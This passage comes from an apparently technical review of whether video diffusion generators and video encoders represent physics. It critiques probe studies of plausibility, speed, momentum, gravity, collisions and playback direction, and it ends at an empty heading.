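A simpler explanation is that coarse steps produce latents unlike any the network was trained on. A diffusion transformer trains on clean latents mixed with fresh random noise. Esmati's team points out that such a mixture is not on the exact path for its video either. Yet other researchers have decoded plausibility and exact quantities such as speed from such mixtures. Probing the same IntPhys videos once with added noise and once by reverse sampling would show how much the exact path matters.

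### Readable layers and influential layers

Esmati and colleagues also tried to find out which blocks matter for producing plausible videos. They started from the recovered noise of 180 possible IntPhys videos and generated each one again, adding random noise to the output of one block at every step. They then ran the new video backwards and applied their plausibility probes to it. For each video, the probes give a surprise score,

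ψ = score for "impossible" − score for "possible",

and the effect of a block is the rise in ψ compared with the same video generated without interference.

| Generator | Most readable block | Blocks whose corruption raised ψ most |
|---|---|---|
| Wan | 22 of 30 | The first nine, especially 3 to 5 |
| CogVideoX | 21 of 30 | The first few, with a smaller rise late on |
| LTX | 17 of 28 | Early and late blocks, less in between |

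In all three generators, the blocks that are easiest to read differ from the ones that do the most harm when corrupted. The researchers conclude that the network establishes physical structure early, but that a linear probe can easily read it only later.

The experiment doesn't isolate physics, however. Noise added at block 3 of Wan passes through 26 more blocks, while noise added at block 22 passes through seven. Early corruption may therefore do more damage to everything in the picture, including colours and outlines. Joseph's team partly ruled this out for V-JEPA 2 by checking that still-image classification survived, but this experiment has no such comparison.

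The harm score is also weak because it comes from the same kind of probe that measured readability, trained on undamaged IntPhys videos. Smeared or flickering videos are unlike anything in that training set, so the probe could score them as more "impossible" even when they contain no physical violation. Esmati's team acknowledges that the measure may inherit the probe's biases. Human ratings of the regenerated videos, or a program that tracks the objects in them, would provide an independent measure.

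Even so, it is plausible that probes read information best in different layers from those where it affects the output, because better-controlled experiments have found this gap in other networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the tokens on the objects, but patching those tokens no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied a language model that infers its conversation partner's level of expertise. Probes read this best at layer 8, but changing it affected the model's behaviour only from around layer 36.

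In that language model, the layer where a probe works best comes long before the influential layers, whereas in Wan it comes after them. Probe accuracy therefore does not reliably show where a network uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends intervening on the specific information instead. In Wan, this could be done by patching activations between matched videos with and without a hidden ball.

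### Why a better probe score need not mean more knowledge

Ghorbani's objection starts from the order in which a diffusion model computes things. At each step, the network turns its noisy input and the text prompt into activations, and it computes its clean estimate of the finished sample from those activations and the noisy input. Processing data can't add information about the world to it. If y is any fact about the final sample, such as whether it breaks a physical law, then

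I(y; clean estimate) ≤ I(y; activations, noisy input) ≤ I(y; noisy input, prompt).

Here I(y; X) is mutual information, the amount by which X reduces uncertainty about y for someone with unlimited computing power. (In some models the prompt also enters the computation at every layer, and the middle term must then include it.)

The left-hand inequality trivially implies that a generator "knows" at least as much as it "shows", because the activations and the noisy input together always contain all the information in the estimate. This is true even if the generator is badly trained.

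The same limit applies to real test videos. With reverse sampling, the activations depend only on the clean latent and the prompt, so any information about plausibility that Esmati's probes decode must already have been in those two inputs.

Mutual information is a poor measure of what probes find, because probes don't have unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in code. In principle the coded text contains everything in the plain text, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They define usable information relative to a family V of permitted readouts, for instance all linear probes:

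I_V(X → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | X).

H_V(y) is the lowest average prediction loss that a readout in V can achieve without X, and H_V(y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation, such as when someone decodes a message. Esmati found this kind of growth with probes.

Usable information also gives a better way to test whether the activations hold something the baseline lacks. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the layer. The difference in their scores measures what the layer adds. Most studies instead compare a probe on the layer with a probe on the baseline, which does not measure this. The paper gives the example of a language model layer that records the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run". A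 probe on that layer would score worse than a probe on the plain words, since most words are unambiguous, but the layer would still supply the information that the plain words lack.

The natural baseline for a generator is its own estimate of the clean video. If the activations hold usable knowledge that this estimate lacks, a readout of both should beat an equally well-tuned readout of the estimate alone.

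### Balance, flight and falling in generated motion

Ghorbani ran this comparison on models that turn a text prompt into six seconds of human movement. The models output a moving skeleton, so a program can compute its physics exactly from the joint positions, which is much harder with generated video. Ghorbani tested MotionDiffuse and two versions of MDM, one with 50 denoising steps and one with 1,000, aiming to find hidden physical knowledge and use it to stop bad samples early.

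At first, the 50-step MDM seemed to hold physical knowledge that its motion estimates did not show. One fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the final motion's balance with an R² of 0.84. Balance here means how far the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its speed, lies inside or outside the area supported by the feet. Calculating balance directly from the model's estimate of the clean motion at the same step gave an R² of 0.78, and a linear probe on that estimate gave 0.72.

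The advantage disappeared once the estimate and the layer had equally good readouts. When readouts could be small neural networks and each was tuned on prompts set aside for tuning, the estimate scored 0.889 and the layer 0.863. Combining them also scored 0.889, no better than the estimate alone. Results were similar for flight, meaning whether the feet are off the ground. For balance, the lack of improvement is informative because an artificial signal planted in the layer, worth only 0.005 in R², produced a clear gain in the same test.

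The exception was how fast a jumping body falls. For each stretch in the air, the program fits a curve to the height of the centre of mass,

height = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t²,

and takes −2a₂ as the fall rate, which is 9.81 m/s² for a real body in free fall. On prompts that mostly describe jumps, the estimate alone predicted the final fall rate with an R² of 0.351. Adding one layer raised this to 0.428. For readouts that minimise squared error, the change in R² converts directly into usable information:

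½ ln[(1 − 0.351) / (1 − 0.428)] = ½ ln(0.649 / 0.572) ≈ 0.063 nats.

That is about a tenth of a bit. Fall rates in these motions have a standard deviation of 2.24 m/s², so adding the layer reduces the typical prediction error from about 1.80 to 1.69 m/s². The gain is small but appears real. It persisted when the readouts also received the text prompt, and in frames where the estimate already placed the body in the air, so the layer provided more than the timing of the jump.

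The gain also shrank during denoising, from 0.077 at one fifth of the process to 0.043 at two fifths and below 0.02 by three fifths. Some decline was inevitable because the estimate determines the final motion at the last step. The 1,000-step version of MDM gave a similar gain at first, but the gain in MotionDiffuse was 0.025 and disappeared in one of two repeat analyses. At most, then, information about falling appears in these layers somewhat earlier than in the estimate.

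Ghorbani also found that which method did better could depend on the amount of training data. With 52 training prompts, calculating balance directly from the estimate beat the linear probe on the layer, but with 100 the probe did better. The calculation needs almost no fitting, while the probe has 512 weights to learn. The IntPhys development set is about as small, so rankings on it could also change with more data.

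These results don't rule out hidden knowledge in video generators, which are far larger and must model much more than a skeleton. The inequality also allows the activations to contain more information than estimated, so a stronger readout might still find something about balance or flight in MDM's layers.

### Plausibility in Wan's clean latent

A direct test on video was possible for one part of the original claim, that the clean latent carries no physical signal. Ghorbani compressed the IntPhys development videos with Wan's autoencoder and tried several readouts:

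| Readout of the clean latent | Per video (%) | Pairwise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole video | 50.1 | 52.1 |
| 4 × 4 grid of averages at each time step | 50.9 | 54.4 |
| The grid plus its changes between time steps | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| Size of the changes only, ignoring their sign | 61.8 | 77.9 |
| The grid plus the size of its changes | 62.1 | 79.6 |

The top row reproduces the chance-level result that Esmati's team reported. Linear readouts that kept more detail also failed. Taking the absolute value of each change, a single fixed operation, made plausibility readable. Suppose an object raises a number in one part of the grid by 1 when it appears from nowhere and lowers it by 1 when it vanishes. Both events are impossible, but a linear probe on the signed changes has to score them in opposite directions. Taking the absolute value turns both changes into 1, so the probe can score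 them the same way.

This operation has no trained weights, so the signal must already be in the latent. A linear probe does fail there, but it is wrong to infer that the transformer creates the signal.

The transformer still seems to do something useful. When videos were judged one at a time, the absolute changes scored only 62%, compared with 81% for the probes on Wan's transformer. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 81% also includes InfLevel and averages over blocks, but the gap is wide. The pairwise score of 78% is closer to 81%, but pairwise comparison is an easier test.

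The readout based on absolute changes may depend little on remembering objects. It adds up separate terms, each from two neighbouring time steps. As with V-JEPA's surprise scores, the matched design of IntPhys cancels the terms from well before or after the join between frames, leaving only abrupt changes near it. An object that vanishes in plain view would cause such a change, but the autoencoder might also cause one because it blends neighbouring frames.

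Internò and colleagues also measure how abruptly a network's vectors change between frames. They compared one of their measures with a brain signal that reflects how many objects a person is keeping track of, recorded while people watched impossible reappearances. Both rose when too many objects came out from behind a screen. While the objects were hidden, the brain signal stayed high but the network measure fell almost to zero. A score can therefore rise in response to violations of permanence even if nothing in the system keeps track of a hidden object.

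The probes on Wan's transformer might rely on the same kind of abrupt change, in a form that is easier to decode. Testing them only on scenes where the violation happens entirely behind a screen would help settle this.

### Predicting a generator's own failures

The probes recognised impossible events in IntPhys videos, which a game engine had made. But "know more than they show" suggests that when a generator produces an impossible video of its own, its activations indicate the mistake. IntPhys can't test this, the most interesting form of the claim, but *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) came closer.

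One study used about 4,500 videos from seven generators, which people had rated for physical common sense. The researchers added noise to each compressed video, ran it once through CogVideoX-2B and fitted linear probes to the activations to predict the ratings. The best AUC was 0.638, at block 10 and the highest of three noise levels, compared with 0.537 for the same probe on the noisy latent. Part of this could come from recognising which generator made a video, so the researchers repeated the test within each generator's videos. The AUC then ranged from 0.534 to 0.712, which indicates that the signal is present but weak.

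Tang and colleagues next trained a small network, called a verifier, for each of three generators, using the generator's activations and rated videos it had produced. The verifiers' AUCs on held-out videos ranged from 0.657 to 0.684. When sampling from CogVideoX-2B, the researchers started four videos, dropped the two with the lowest verifier scores partway through, dropped one more later, and finished the last. This took 37% less time than finishing all four and choosing one with the verifier, and both methods scored 0.515 on a benchmark of 160 physics prompts.

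The paper compares this with a score of 0.370 for the unmodified generator, but most of that improvement can't come from the verifier, because dropping videos at random scored 0.490. The verifier accounts for the remaining 0.025. The researchers attribute the difference between 0.370 and 0.490 to sampling several videos, but picking one of four at random is on average no better than generating one. Differences in set-up are a more likely cause, since the 0.370 comes from the benchmark's original publication.

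The verifier had a larger effect on CogVideoX-5B when the researchers used it to steer generation. At a few steps, they nudged the unfinished video in the direction that most increased the verifier's score. This raised the benchmark score from 0.363 to 0.496, while selection alone had barely changed it. On Wan, steering brought no benefit over selection. The steering result is better evidence than the noise experiment because the benchmark's judges, which include GPT-4o, are independent of the probe. A nudge of the same size in a random direction would have been a valuable control. Even with that control, the result would show only that the verifier's signal can improve a video, not that the generator normally uses it.

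*LikePhys* (2025) tests a generator without a trained probe by comparing its denoising error on matched valid and impossible videos. If the physical information shaped the generator's predictions, the error should be higher on the impossible videos. Internò and colleagues describe twelve video generators as performing near chance on this benchmark. When Tang and colleagues applied the method to their own rated videos, its AUC was 0.554 for CogVideoX-2B, 0.488 for CogVideoX-5B and 0.627 for Wan, lower than the trained verifier's each time. The verifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples, but the gap fits the idea that a generator's activations contain more information about plausibility than its predictions reflect.

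This work lacks a comparison with the clean estimate. A generator's estimate can be turned into a rough preview partway through sampling, and a well-trained readout of that preview might predict failures just as well, as it did in the 50-step MDM. The most common fault there was a body floating above the floor. Checking whether the estimate already floated one fifth of the way through denoising caught 59% of the faulty samples, and four in five of the samples it flagged were faulty. Probes on the layers saved about as much computing time as this check, but neither saved much. Even a perfect detector would have saved at most 15% compared with finishing every sample and discarding the bad ones.

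### What remains of the claim

Good evidence shows that video diffusion transformers make physical plausibility much easier to read with a linear probe than it is in their input, even though nobody trained them to do this. The claim that they construct information missing from the input is wrong. Nobody has tested in video whether they hold usable knowledge that their own estimate lacks, and results from motion models suggest that any such knowledge may be slight and short-lived.

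Ghorbani recommends five checks before anyone concludes that a generator knows more than it shows:

1. Read the clean estimate with the same kinds of readout as the activations, tuned as carefully, and report what each layer adds to it. Plant an artificial signal to confirm that the test could detect a gain.
2. Compare samples that share a prompt or scene, so that recognising the prompt or scene can't produce the result, and report how the scores change with the amount of training data.
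3. Try simple fixed transformations of the input before concluding that it lacks a property.
4. Find out what makes the target vary. In the motion data, a score for "gravity" mostly measured whether a body floated or fell, not how fast it fell.
5. When using a probe to stop bad samples early, compare it with a score for the decoded preview, and report how much a perfect detector would save.

The video studies meet these conditions only in part. Esmati's team compared videos within scenes, and Tang's team included random selection, but neither tested what a layer adds to the clean estimate. Ghorbani proposes testing this with a quantity that a program can measure in the finished video, such as the fall rate of a tracked object. Researchers would record the activations while the generator makes the video, decode its clean estimate at the same steps, and check whether the two together predict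 the quantity better than the decoded estimate alone.

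## Where a video generator stores speed, momentum and gravity

A video can be implausible for many reasons, so a probe for plausibility reveals little about what a network represents. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, instead tested whether linear probes could read the speed, direction and momentum of balls from three video generators. They made the videos with a physics simulator, which records the true values for every ball.

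The videos cover three scenarios, with 200 clips of 3.4 seconds each. In the rolling clips, one ball, seen from above, crosses a wooden floor at constant speed. In the collision clips, two moving balls hit each other and bounce apart without losing energy. In the projectile clips, a ball flies through the air under gravity that varies from clip to clip but is always around a fiftieth of the Earth's, to keep the ball off the ground. A generator that had only learned how fast things normally fall would therefore get the gravity wrong.

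The generators were Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion), in versions that continue from a first frame. The researchers compressed each clip, mixed it with noise, ran the network on it once and recorded the activations. They used six mixtures, from 99% noise down to 14%. Their probes were ridge regressions, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights:

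minimise Σ (y − W h − b)² + λ‖W‖².

Here y is the true value and h is usually the average activation over a small disc that follows the ball. The input baseline is the same kind of probe fitted to the same disc in the noisy latent, combined with the compressed first frame.

### What the probes could read

The table gives R² on held-out clips with equal parts video and noise, averaged over ten blocks of each network. The margin over the input baseline is in brackets.

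| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
| Rolling direction, x-axis | 0.99 (+0.07) | 0.99 (+0.25) | 0.87 (−0.01) |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 (+0.24) | 0.76 (+0.54) | 0.58 (−0.01) |
| Angle between the balls' paths | 0.54 (+0.59) | 0.33 (+0.31) | 0.03 (−0.02) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |
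| Launch angle | 0.95 (+0.69) | 0.92 (+0.58) | 0.83 (+0.65) |

With less noise, the ball's motion can be read from the latent itself, and the activations' margin over the linear baseline shrinks for speed and direction. For gravity and launch angle, the activations still beat the baseline by 0.40 to 0.69 in all three generators, even at the cleanest input measured. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs this information, but as Ghorbani argues, such a margin shows only that the information has become easier to read.

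The simulator gives every ball the same density, so a ball's size reveals its mass. The researchers did this deliberately, because nobody could work out momentum from a video without some clue to mass. The probe's success at reading momentum therefore doesn't show that a generator can infer mass from how a ball behaves in a collision.

In these generators, speed, momentum and gravity are readable from the first few blocks to the last, with no abrupt jump, so locating them is mostly a matter of finding which tokens hold them. In the encoders that Joseph and colleagues studied, by contrast, direction became readable abruptly, about a third of the way through the network.

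### The object's own tokens

The disc covers only 1% to 2% of the tokens, but in the rolling and projectile clips it gives better readings than an average over the whole sequence. For gravity, switching from the disc to the full average lowers R² from 0.92 to 0.13 in Wan, from 0.90 to 0.23 in CogVideoX and from 0.61 to 0.17 in Open-Sora. Some of this drop is dilution, since the full average mixes each token on the ball with dozens from the background. For total momentum, however, the full average gives better readings than the disc in all three generators (0.82, 0.90 and 0.64), perhaps because total momentum is a property of the pair of balls.

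The disc also helps the probe, because its position comes from the simulator and so follows the ball's true path. If a token's activations reveal where the token sits in the picture, averaging them over the disc gives the probe information about that path, and so about speed and direction, even if the network doesn't represent the ball's motion.

Two decoy discs test how much probes can learn about direction from the disc's path alone. One moves exactly like the ball but on the opposite side of the picture. Probes on it could still read direction to some extent, so the path does reveal some information, but probes on the disc that follows the ball did substantially better. The other decoy stays at the mirror image of the ball's starting position, and probes on it did much worse. The tokens on the ball therefore contain more information about direction than the disc's path reveals.

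The researchers ran the decoys only on inputs that were half noise. Their most striking claim is about the noisiest inputs, where speed and direction could already be read from the activations while the baseline was at chance. Without decoys at that noise level, it is unclear how much of the result comes from where the disc was placed.

### Speed from a single frame

A photograph of a ball doesn't show how fast the ball is moving. Working out its speed takes at least two positions, and working out gravity, which changes that speed, takes at least three. If a probe can read either from the tokens for one moment, attention must have brought in information from other moments.

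The autoencoder compresses four frames into each time step of the latent, and CogVideoX then pairs those steps, so each of its tokens covers eight frames. Some information about speed is therefore in the latent before the transformer starts. Gravity is a cleaner test. From a single time step, R² for gravity was 0.07 to 0.12 on the clean latent and 0.41 to 0.81 on the activations. Results from the pixels of a single frame were at chance. Kneifl and colleagues describe the information as computed globally but stored locally.

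The gap probably overstates how much the network gathers across time, because the ball's height at a single moment is a clue to gravity. All the balls start at about the same height, so one that is low late in the clip has probably been falling under stronger gravity. Given the ranges the simulator used, the ball's height halfway through the clip should account for about 20% of the variation in gravity, and its height in the last frame for 53%. Pixels cut out around the ball don't reveal its height, but a token's activations may. Height could therefore explain much of the lowest score on the activations, though not the highest. Repeating the single-moment test on the moving decoy would show how large the effect is.

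### New scenes

A probe might also rely on something specific to the scene it was fitted on. To check this, the researchers applied their probes to clips with one change each: a checkerboard floor, a drinks can instead of a ball, a slanted camera, or five colliding balls instead of two.

The probes seemed to fail when applied unchanged to new scenes, with a median R² of 0.16 and negative scores in 26 of 57 cases. But their readings still rose and fell with the true values, with a median correlation of 0.90. A probe that gives 11, 12 and 13 when the truth is 1, 2 and 3 has a perfect correlation and an R² of −149. Kneifl's team therefore used ten clips from each new scene to correct the scale and offset, leaving the relative weights unchanged. This raised the median R² to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.98 in the original scenes. Open-Sora reached only 0.30, compared with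 0.84 in the original scenes. The probes did worst with the slanted camera.

Probes on the whole-sequence average worked for the can but failed on the other three changes. This is good evidence that the readings from the disc don't depend on the background. But none of the tests applied a probe fitted on one scenario to another. If a probe fitted on rolling balls could read the speed of a flying ball, that would be better evidence of a single, general representation of speed.

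### Making a ball roll the other way

A generator may not use the information a probe can read, so the researchers also tried to change the motion itself. They prompted each generator to make a ball roll off to the left or right, used 52 random seeds for which each one made it roll left, and tried to make it roll right instead. They fitted a new probe with separate weights for each token (32,760 in Wan) and used those weights as the steering direction. During the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, at one block, they rotated each token's activations about a quarter of the way towards that token's part of the steering direction.

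Software then tracked the ball in the finished video. This is a much stronger test than the encoder steering experiments, where Alam and Joseph's team measured success with a probe on the layer they had altered. The table gives percentages of clips.

| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed right: rolls right | 45 | 35 | 31 |
| Prompt asks for right: rolls right | 30 | 1.7 | 4 |
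| Pushed left: rolls right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushed left: still rolls left | 77 | 50 | 33 |

(Three of the figures, 45, 30 and 1.7, don't correspond to a whole number of clips out of 52, so the number of seeds may have varied slightly.)

The push clearly affects direction, since pushing right often reversed the ball and pushing left never did. But it failed more often than it worked, and Wan's small advantage over a simple prompt could be chance. The last row shows a serious side effect. Pushing left on a ball already rolling left should change nothing, but in Open-Sora two thirds of the balls no longer rolled clearly left. The tracker couldn't classify these clips, partly because some had degraded pictures or objects that appeared from nowhere.

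A push in a random direction would have been a useful extra control. Disrupting the clip early may cause a generator to set the ball's direction anew, and the ball would then sometimes go right by chance. The leftward push can't rule this out, because it both disrupts the clip and favours left.

It is also unclear what the push changes. A probe with separate weights for every token can detect that a ball rolls right just from its position on the right of the picture in the last frames. Pushing along those weights may then put a ball there, and the rest of the network may fill in a path leading to it. In that case, the push would control the ball's position at each moment, and the model would not need a variable for direction of motion. When the researchers used one average vector for all tokens instead, the picture smeared or slid sideways before the ball changed course. They also found no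 way to steer speed, momentum or gravity, so the evidence that a generator uses the information the probes read is limited to rolling direction.

### Before and after a collision

The collision clips come closest to testing physical causation. When two balls of masses m₁ and m₂ collide without losing energy, the velocity of ball 1 changes from v₁ to

v₁′ = v₁ − [2m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)] · [(v₁ − v₂) · n] n,

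where n is a vector of length one along the line between their centres. The new velocity depends on both masses, both earlier velocities and the angle of impact. A generator that represented the collision as the cause of the change would have to combine them in roughly this way.

Kneifl's team tried to read each ball's speed after contact from the time steps before contact, and its speed before contact from the time steps after contact. Each figure is a percentage of the R² they got when they read the same speed from the part of the clip where it occurred.

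| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed after contact, read from before | 80 | 57 | 51 |
| Speed before contact, read from after | 67 | 51 | 10 |

The two speeds are only weakly correlated across clips (0.22), so a probe can't do this by reading one speed and estimating the other from it.

The top row, which the researchers call "anticipation", isn't evidence of foresight, because the network received the whole clip, mixed with noise, including the frames after the collision. Every token in these transformers can use information from every other token, earlier or later, so the tokens for the moments before contact may simply encode the speed shown in the later frames.

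The difference between the rows is harder to explain. The equation works equally well backwards, so the balls' motion after the collision determines their motion before it just as fully. The network might be biased towards one direction in time. The difference might also simply arise because contact comes 45% of the way through the clip on average, which leaves more frames to draw on after it than before.

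Video generators also don't seem to work out an object's path from earlier events to later ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, followed a small version of Wan 2.1 as it generated a bouncing basketball. In the first few of 50 denoising steps, each frame had several candidate positions for the ball. Once some frames settled on a position, the others attended more strongly to them and shifted to match. An implausible position that settled early could suppress better ones in neighbouring frames. If so, a late frame can determine where the ball is in an earlier one. The main analysis concerns a single prompt, but it fits with Kneifl's success in steering during the first quarter of denoising.

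Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* that chains of collisions are hard to generate because each collision sets up the next, so the model has to compute them in order. They trained generators based on Wan's architecture on videos of five balls bouncing in a box. With attention across the whole clip, errors grew as the clips, and the chains of collisions, got longer. Balls passed through each other, merged or swapped colours. Longer clips did not cause this problem when there was only one ball. Generating the video piece by piece kept errors low and nearly constant even with five balls, and adding layers helped more than making them wider.

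Using more than about 50 denoising steps didn't help. Diaz Chao and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If the first frames determine the future, there is only one correct answer at any noise level, and a perfectly trained network would have to compute all of it in a single pass. Further passes can't add steps to the calculation. The proof doesn't strictly apply to real networks, which are only approximately trained, but the experimental results are consistent with it.

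### What would show that the collision is the cause

Some feasible experiments would test whether a generator calculates the outcome of a collision or copies it from later frames. The simplest is to block any information from passing from tokens after contact to tokens before it. If probes could still read the later speed from the earlier tokens, the network must have calculated it from the motion before contact.

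That would show prediction, but the network could still be relying on the balls' closeness rather than their contact. Testing it on clips in which one ball passes just above the other would show which one it relies on.

The most direct test would be to alter the activations for one ball before contact, as if it were heavier or faster, and let the model generate the rest of the video. The other ball's path should stay the same until the collision and then change by about the amount calculated from the equation. A third ball that nothing hits should move as before. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that their probes read physical states and don't test the laws that connect them.

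*Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides whole objects during training, so the model must infer each one from the others, and reports large gains on counterfactual questions. *Do-JEPA* (2026) argues that hiding an object changes what the model sees but not what happens in the world.

Nobody has yet run the full test on a video generator, and the nearest experiments use simpler models. In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained small networks on lists of object positions and speeds instead of video. They removed a direction associated with contact from each network's internal state, which raised prediction error around collisions in all nine networks, by 0.0032 on average. Removing a random direction raised it by about 0.0014, so a little over half of the effect was specific to contact.

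A similar check in *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives weaker evidence. The model keeps a record of the relation between each pair of objects. Masking the record for a colliding pair lowered the model's AUC for predicting contact from 0.963 to 0.949, but masking the record for a pair that never touched lowered it almost as much, to 0.952.

In the encoder VideoMAEv2, probes detect whether a video contains a collision best at layer 11 (an AUC of 0.815) and the relative motion of objects best in the middle layers, according to *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026).

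### Collisions in generated videos

Researchers can also change the cause in the scene instead of in the activations. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 simulated scenes of chain reactions, averaging 19 objects each. They deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed only its mass, and simulated what would follow. Nine generators then produced videos of the original and altered scenes from a first frame and a description. The scores measure whether motion changed where it should and only there.

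All nine did badly on both. The best scores for leaving unaffected motion alone were only about 0.25 to 0.30 out of 1. Wan 2.1, the same 14-billion-parameter model from which Kneifl's team read speed almost perfectly, scored an overlap of 0.20 for where things moved and 0.06 when the timing also had to match. These results are compatible because Kneifl's probes read motion that was already in the input, whereas here the generator had to produce it.

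The overlap scores are harsh because they penalise a correct response that comes slightly late. Most of the videos also went wrong before causation became relevant. In 84% of the 90 that Li, Xu and colleagues examined closely, the earliest fault was an inconsistent scene or an event that never happened.

Compressing a video can also distort the collisions in it. In *The Latent Clock*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a smaller Wan 2.2 model and LTX-Video continue 224 scenes of a falling ball, and neither produced an accurate bounce. The researchers then compressed and decompressed correct simulated videos without generating anything. Wan 2.1's autoencoder ruined 13% of the collisions, and the worst of the eight autoencoders ruined 58%, usually by giving the ball the wrong speed afterwards. In generators they trained themselves, failures rose from 30% without compression in time to 66% when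 eight frames were compressed into each step. The risk grows with the distance the ball moves during one compressed step, relative to its size.

The balls in Kneifl's study are slow by this measure, approaching each other by at most 4 centimetres per latent step, so compression probably had little effect on the probe results. Compression would matter more in a steering test with faster balls. If the second ball left at the wrong speed, the autoencoder could be the cause even if the transformer had calculated the collision correctly. Running the simulated collision through the autoencoder first would show how accurate the test result could be expected to be.

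## Whether video models represent the order of events

A model that represents a collision as the cause of a ball's motion has to represent that the collision came first. But a model can represent the order of events without representing which events cause which. Sensitivity to shuffled frames and the use of causal attention are both different from representing order or causation.

### Shuffling, reversal, masking and causing

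If the frames of a clip of a woman walking across a room are shuffled, she appears to jump from place to place. A network can detect these jumps by comparing neighbouring frames, without representing which way time runs. The shuffled-video probes of Joseph's team and the frame-order tests of Punzo's team examine the ability to detect such jumps.

Telling forward from reversed playback requires more than detecting jumps between frames, because reversal keeps neighbouring frames together and leaves the size of every change the same. In a reversed clip of snow sliding off a roof, the clue is that the snow rises. Some clips have no such clue, such as one of a swinging pendulum, which looks right in both directions.

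Causal attention limits which frames a network can use and involves no physics. A generator with causal attention that was trained only on reversed films would show shards assembling into a vase, and each frame would still depend only on the frames before it.

A network can represent that the shards of a vase never reassemble without representing that a hammer blow caused the vase to shatter. A clip in which the vase shatters half a second before the hammer arrives is a better test of whether it represents the cause. The clip runs forwards and its motion is smooth, but the blow and the break are in the wrong order.

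### Reading playback direction from an encoder

In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) assembled 212 three-second clips of everyday events such as falls, explosions and cutting, each in a forward and a reversed version. They left out back-and-forth motions, on which people did poorly. On the remaining clips, people identified the direction 89.2% of the time.

In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used these clips to test frozen encoders. They trained an attentive probe on other videos, half of them reversed. The probe scored 85.0% and 88.8% on two sizes of V-JEPA and 81.1% on InternVideo2, another video encoder. It scored between 49.5% and 50.7% on three encoders that process frames mostly one at a time.

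The design controls well for static cues. Both versions of a clip contain the same frames, so a readout that ignores their order gives both the same answer and scores exactly 50%.

This also explains why DINOv2, a still-image encoder, failed with a score of 50.0%. It encodes each frame separately, and the probe takes a weighted sum of the tokens, with weights that depend only on their content. Reversing the clip therefore changes neither the tokens nor the sum. The score results from the probe's design and doesn't show that the sequence of image vectors lacks information about direction. In *Chirality in Action*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) joined DINOv2's frame vectors in order and fitted a linear probe to tell opposite actions apart. This probe reached 79.7%, about the same as V-JEPA's 80.4% with all tokens averaged. Video encoders have the advantage of encoding order in the tokens themselves,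 so averaging the tokens doesn't remove it.

Han's team also tested which layers carry this information. In InternVideo2, the probe's accuracy was near chance at the first layer, rose rapidly from the fifth and was close to human accuracy by the fifteenth. In a version of the encoder trained further to match videos to text, accuracy rose similarly but fell after layer 25 and ended at 49.5%. Perhaps training to match text does little to preserve direction, since many descriptions fit a clip played either way.

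### Opposite actions

Reversing a video artificially can leave unnatural traces, so Bagad and Zisserman used naturally filmed opposites, such as opening and closing a door. These clips reintroduce a static cue, because the last frame may show whether the door ended up open. In their tests with DINOv2, a single frame from either end of a clip worked fairly well, but far less well than the full sequence.

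An order-blind baseline gives a rough idea of how much such cues contribute. The table compares averaged vectors from CLIP, an image encoder, with averaged tokens from V-JEPA. Chance is 50%.

| Videos | CLIP, order ignored (%) | V-JEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something-v2 | 53.5 | 80.4 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Charades | 54.7 | 56.4 |

V-JEPA clearly represents order in the first collection, but its lead in the other two is small. Across all three collections, it scored 96% when an object moved sideways, 66% when an object's state changed and 62% when the number of objects changed. The encoder's information about order seems to be mostly about direction of motion, and weaker for the changes of state that causes often produce.

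*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on 17 pairs of kitchen actions, each pair involving the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. The probes scored 63% to 68% on three generations of V-JEPA, 61% on VideoPrism and 57% on VideoMAEv2. The oldest V-JEPA scored highest, although its successor trained on eleven times as many clips. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that the end states still differ within each pair.

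The original VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, scored 80.3% in Bagad and Zisserman's test on Something-Something-v2, level with V-JEPA. The conclusion that only models trained to predict learned vectors encode directional meaning is therefore too strong. Part of the evidence for that conclusion is also hard to interpret, because it compares each token's vector before and after the video is reversed. Unless the tokens are matched by moment, the same token covers a different frame after reversal, so its vector would change even in an encoder with no information about direction.

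### Where video-language models lose the order

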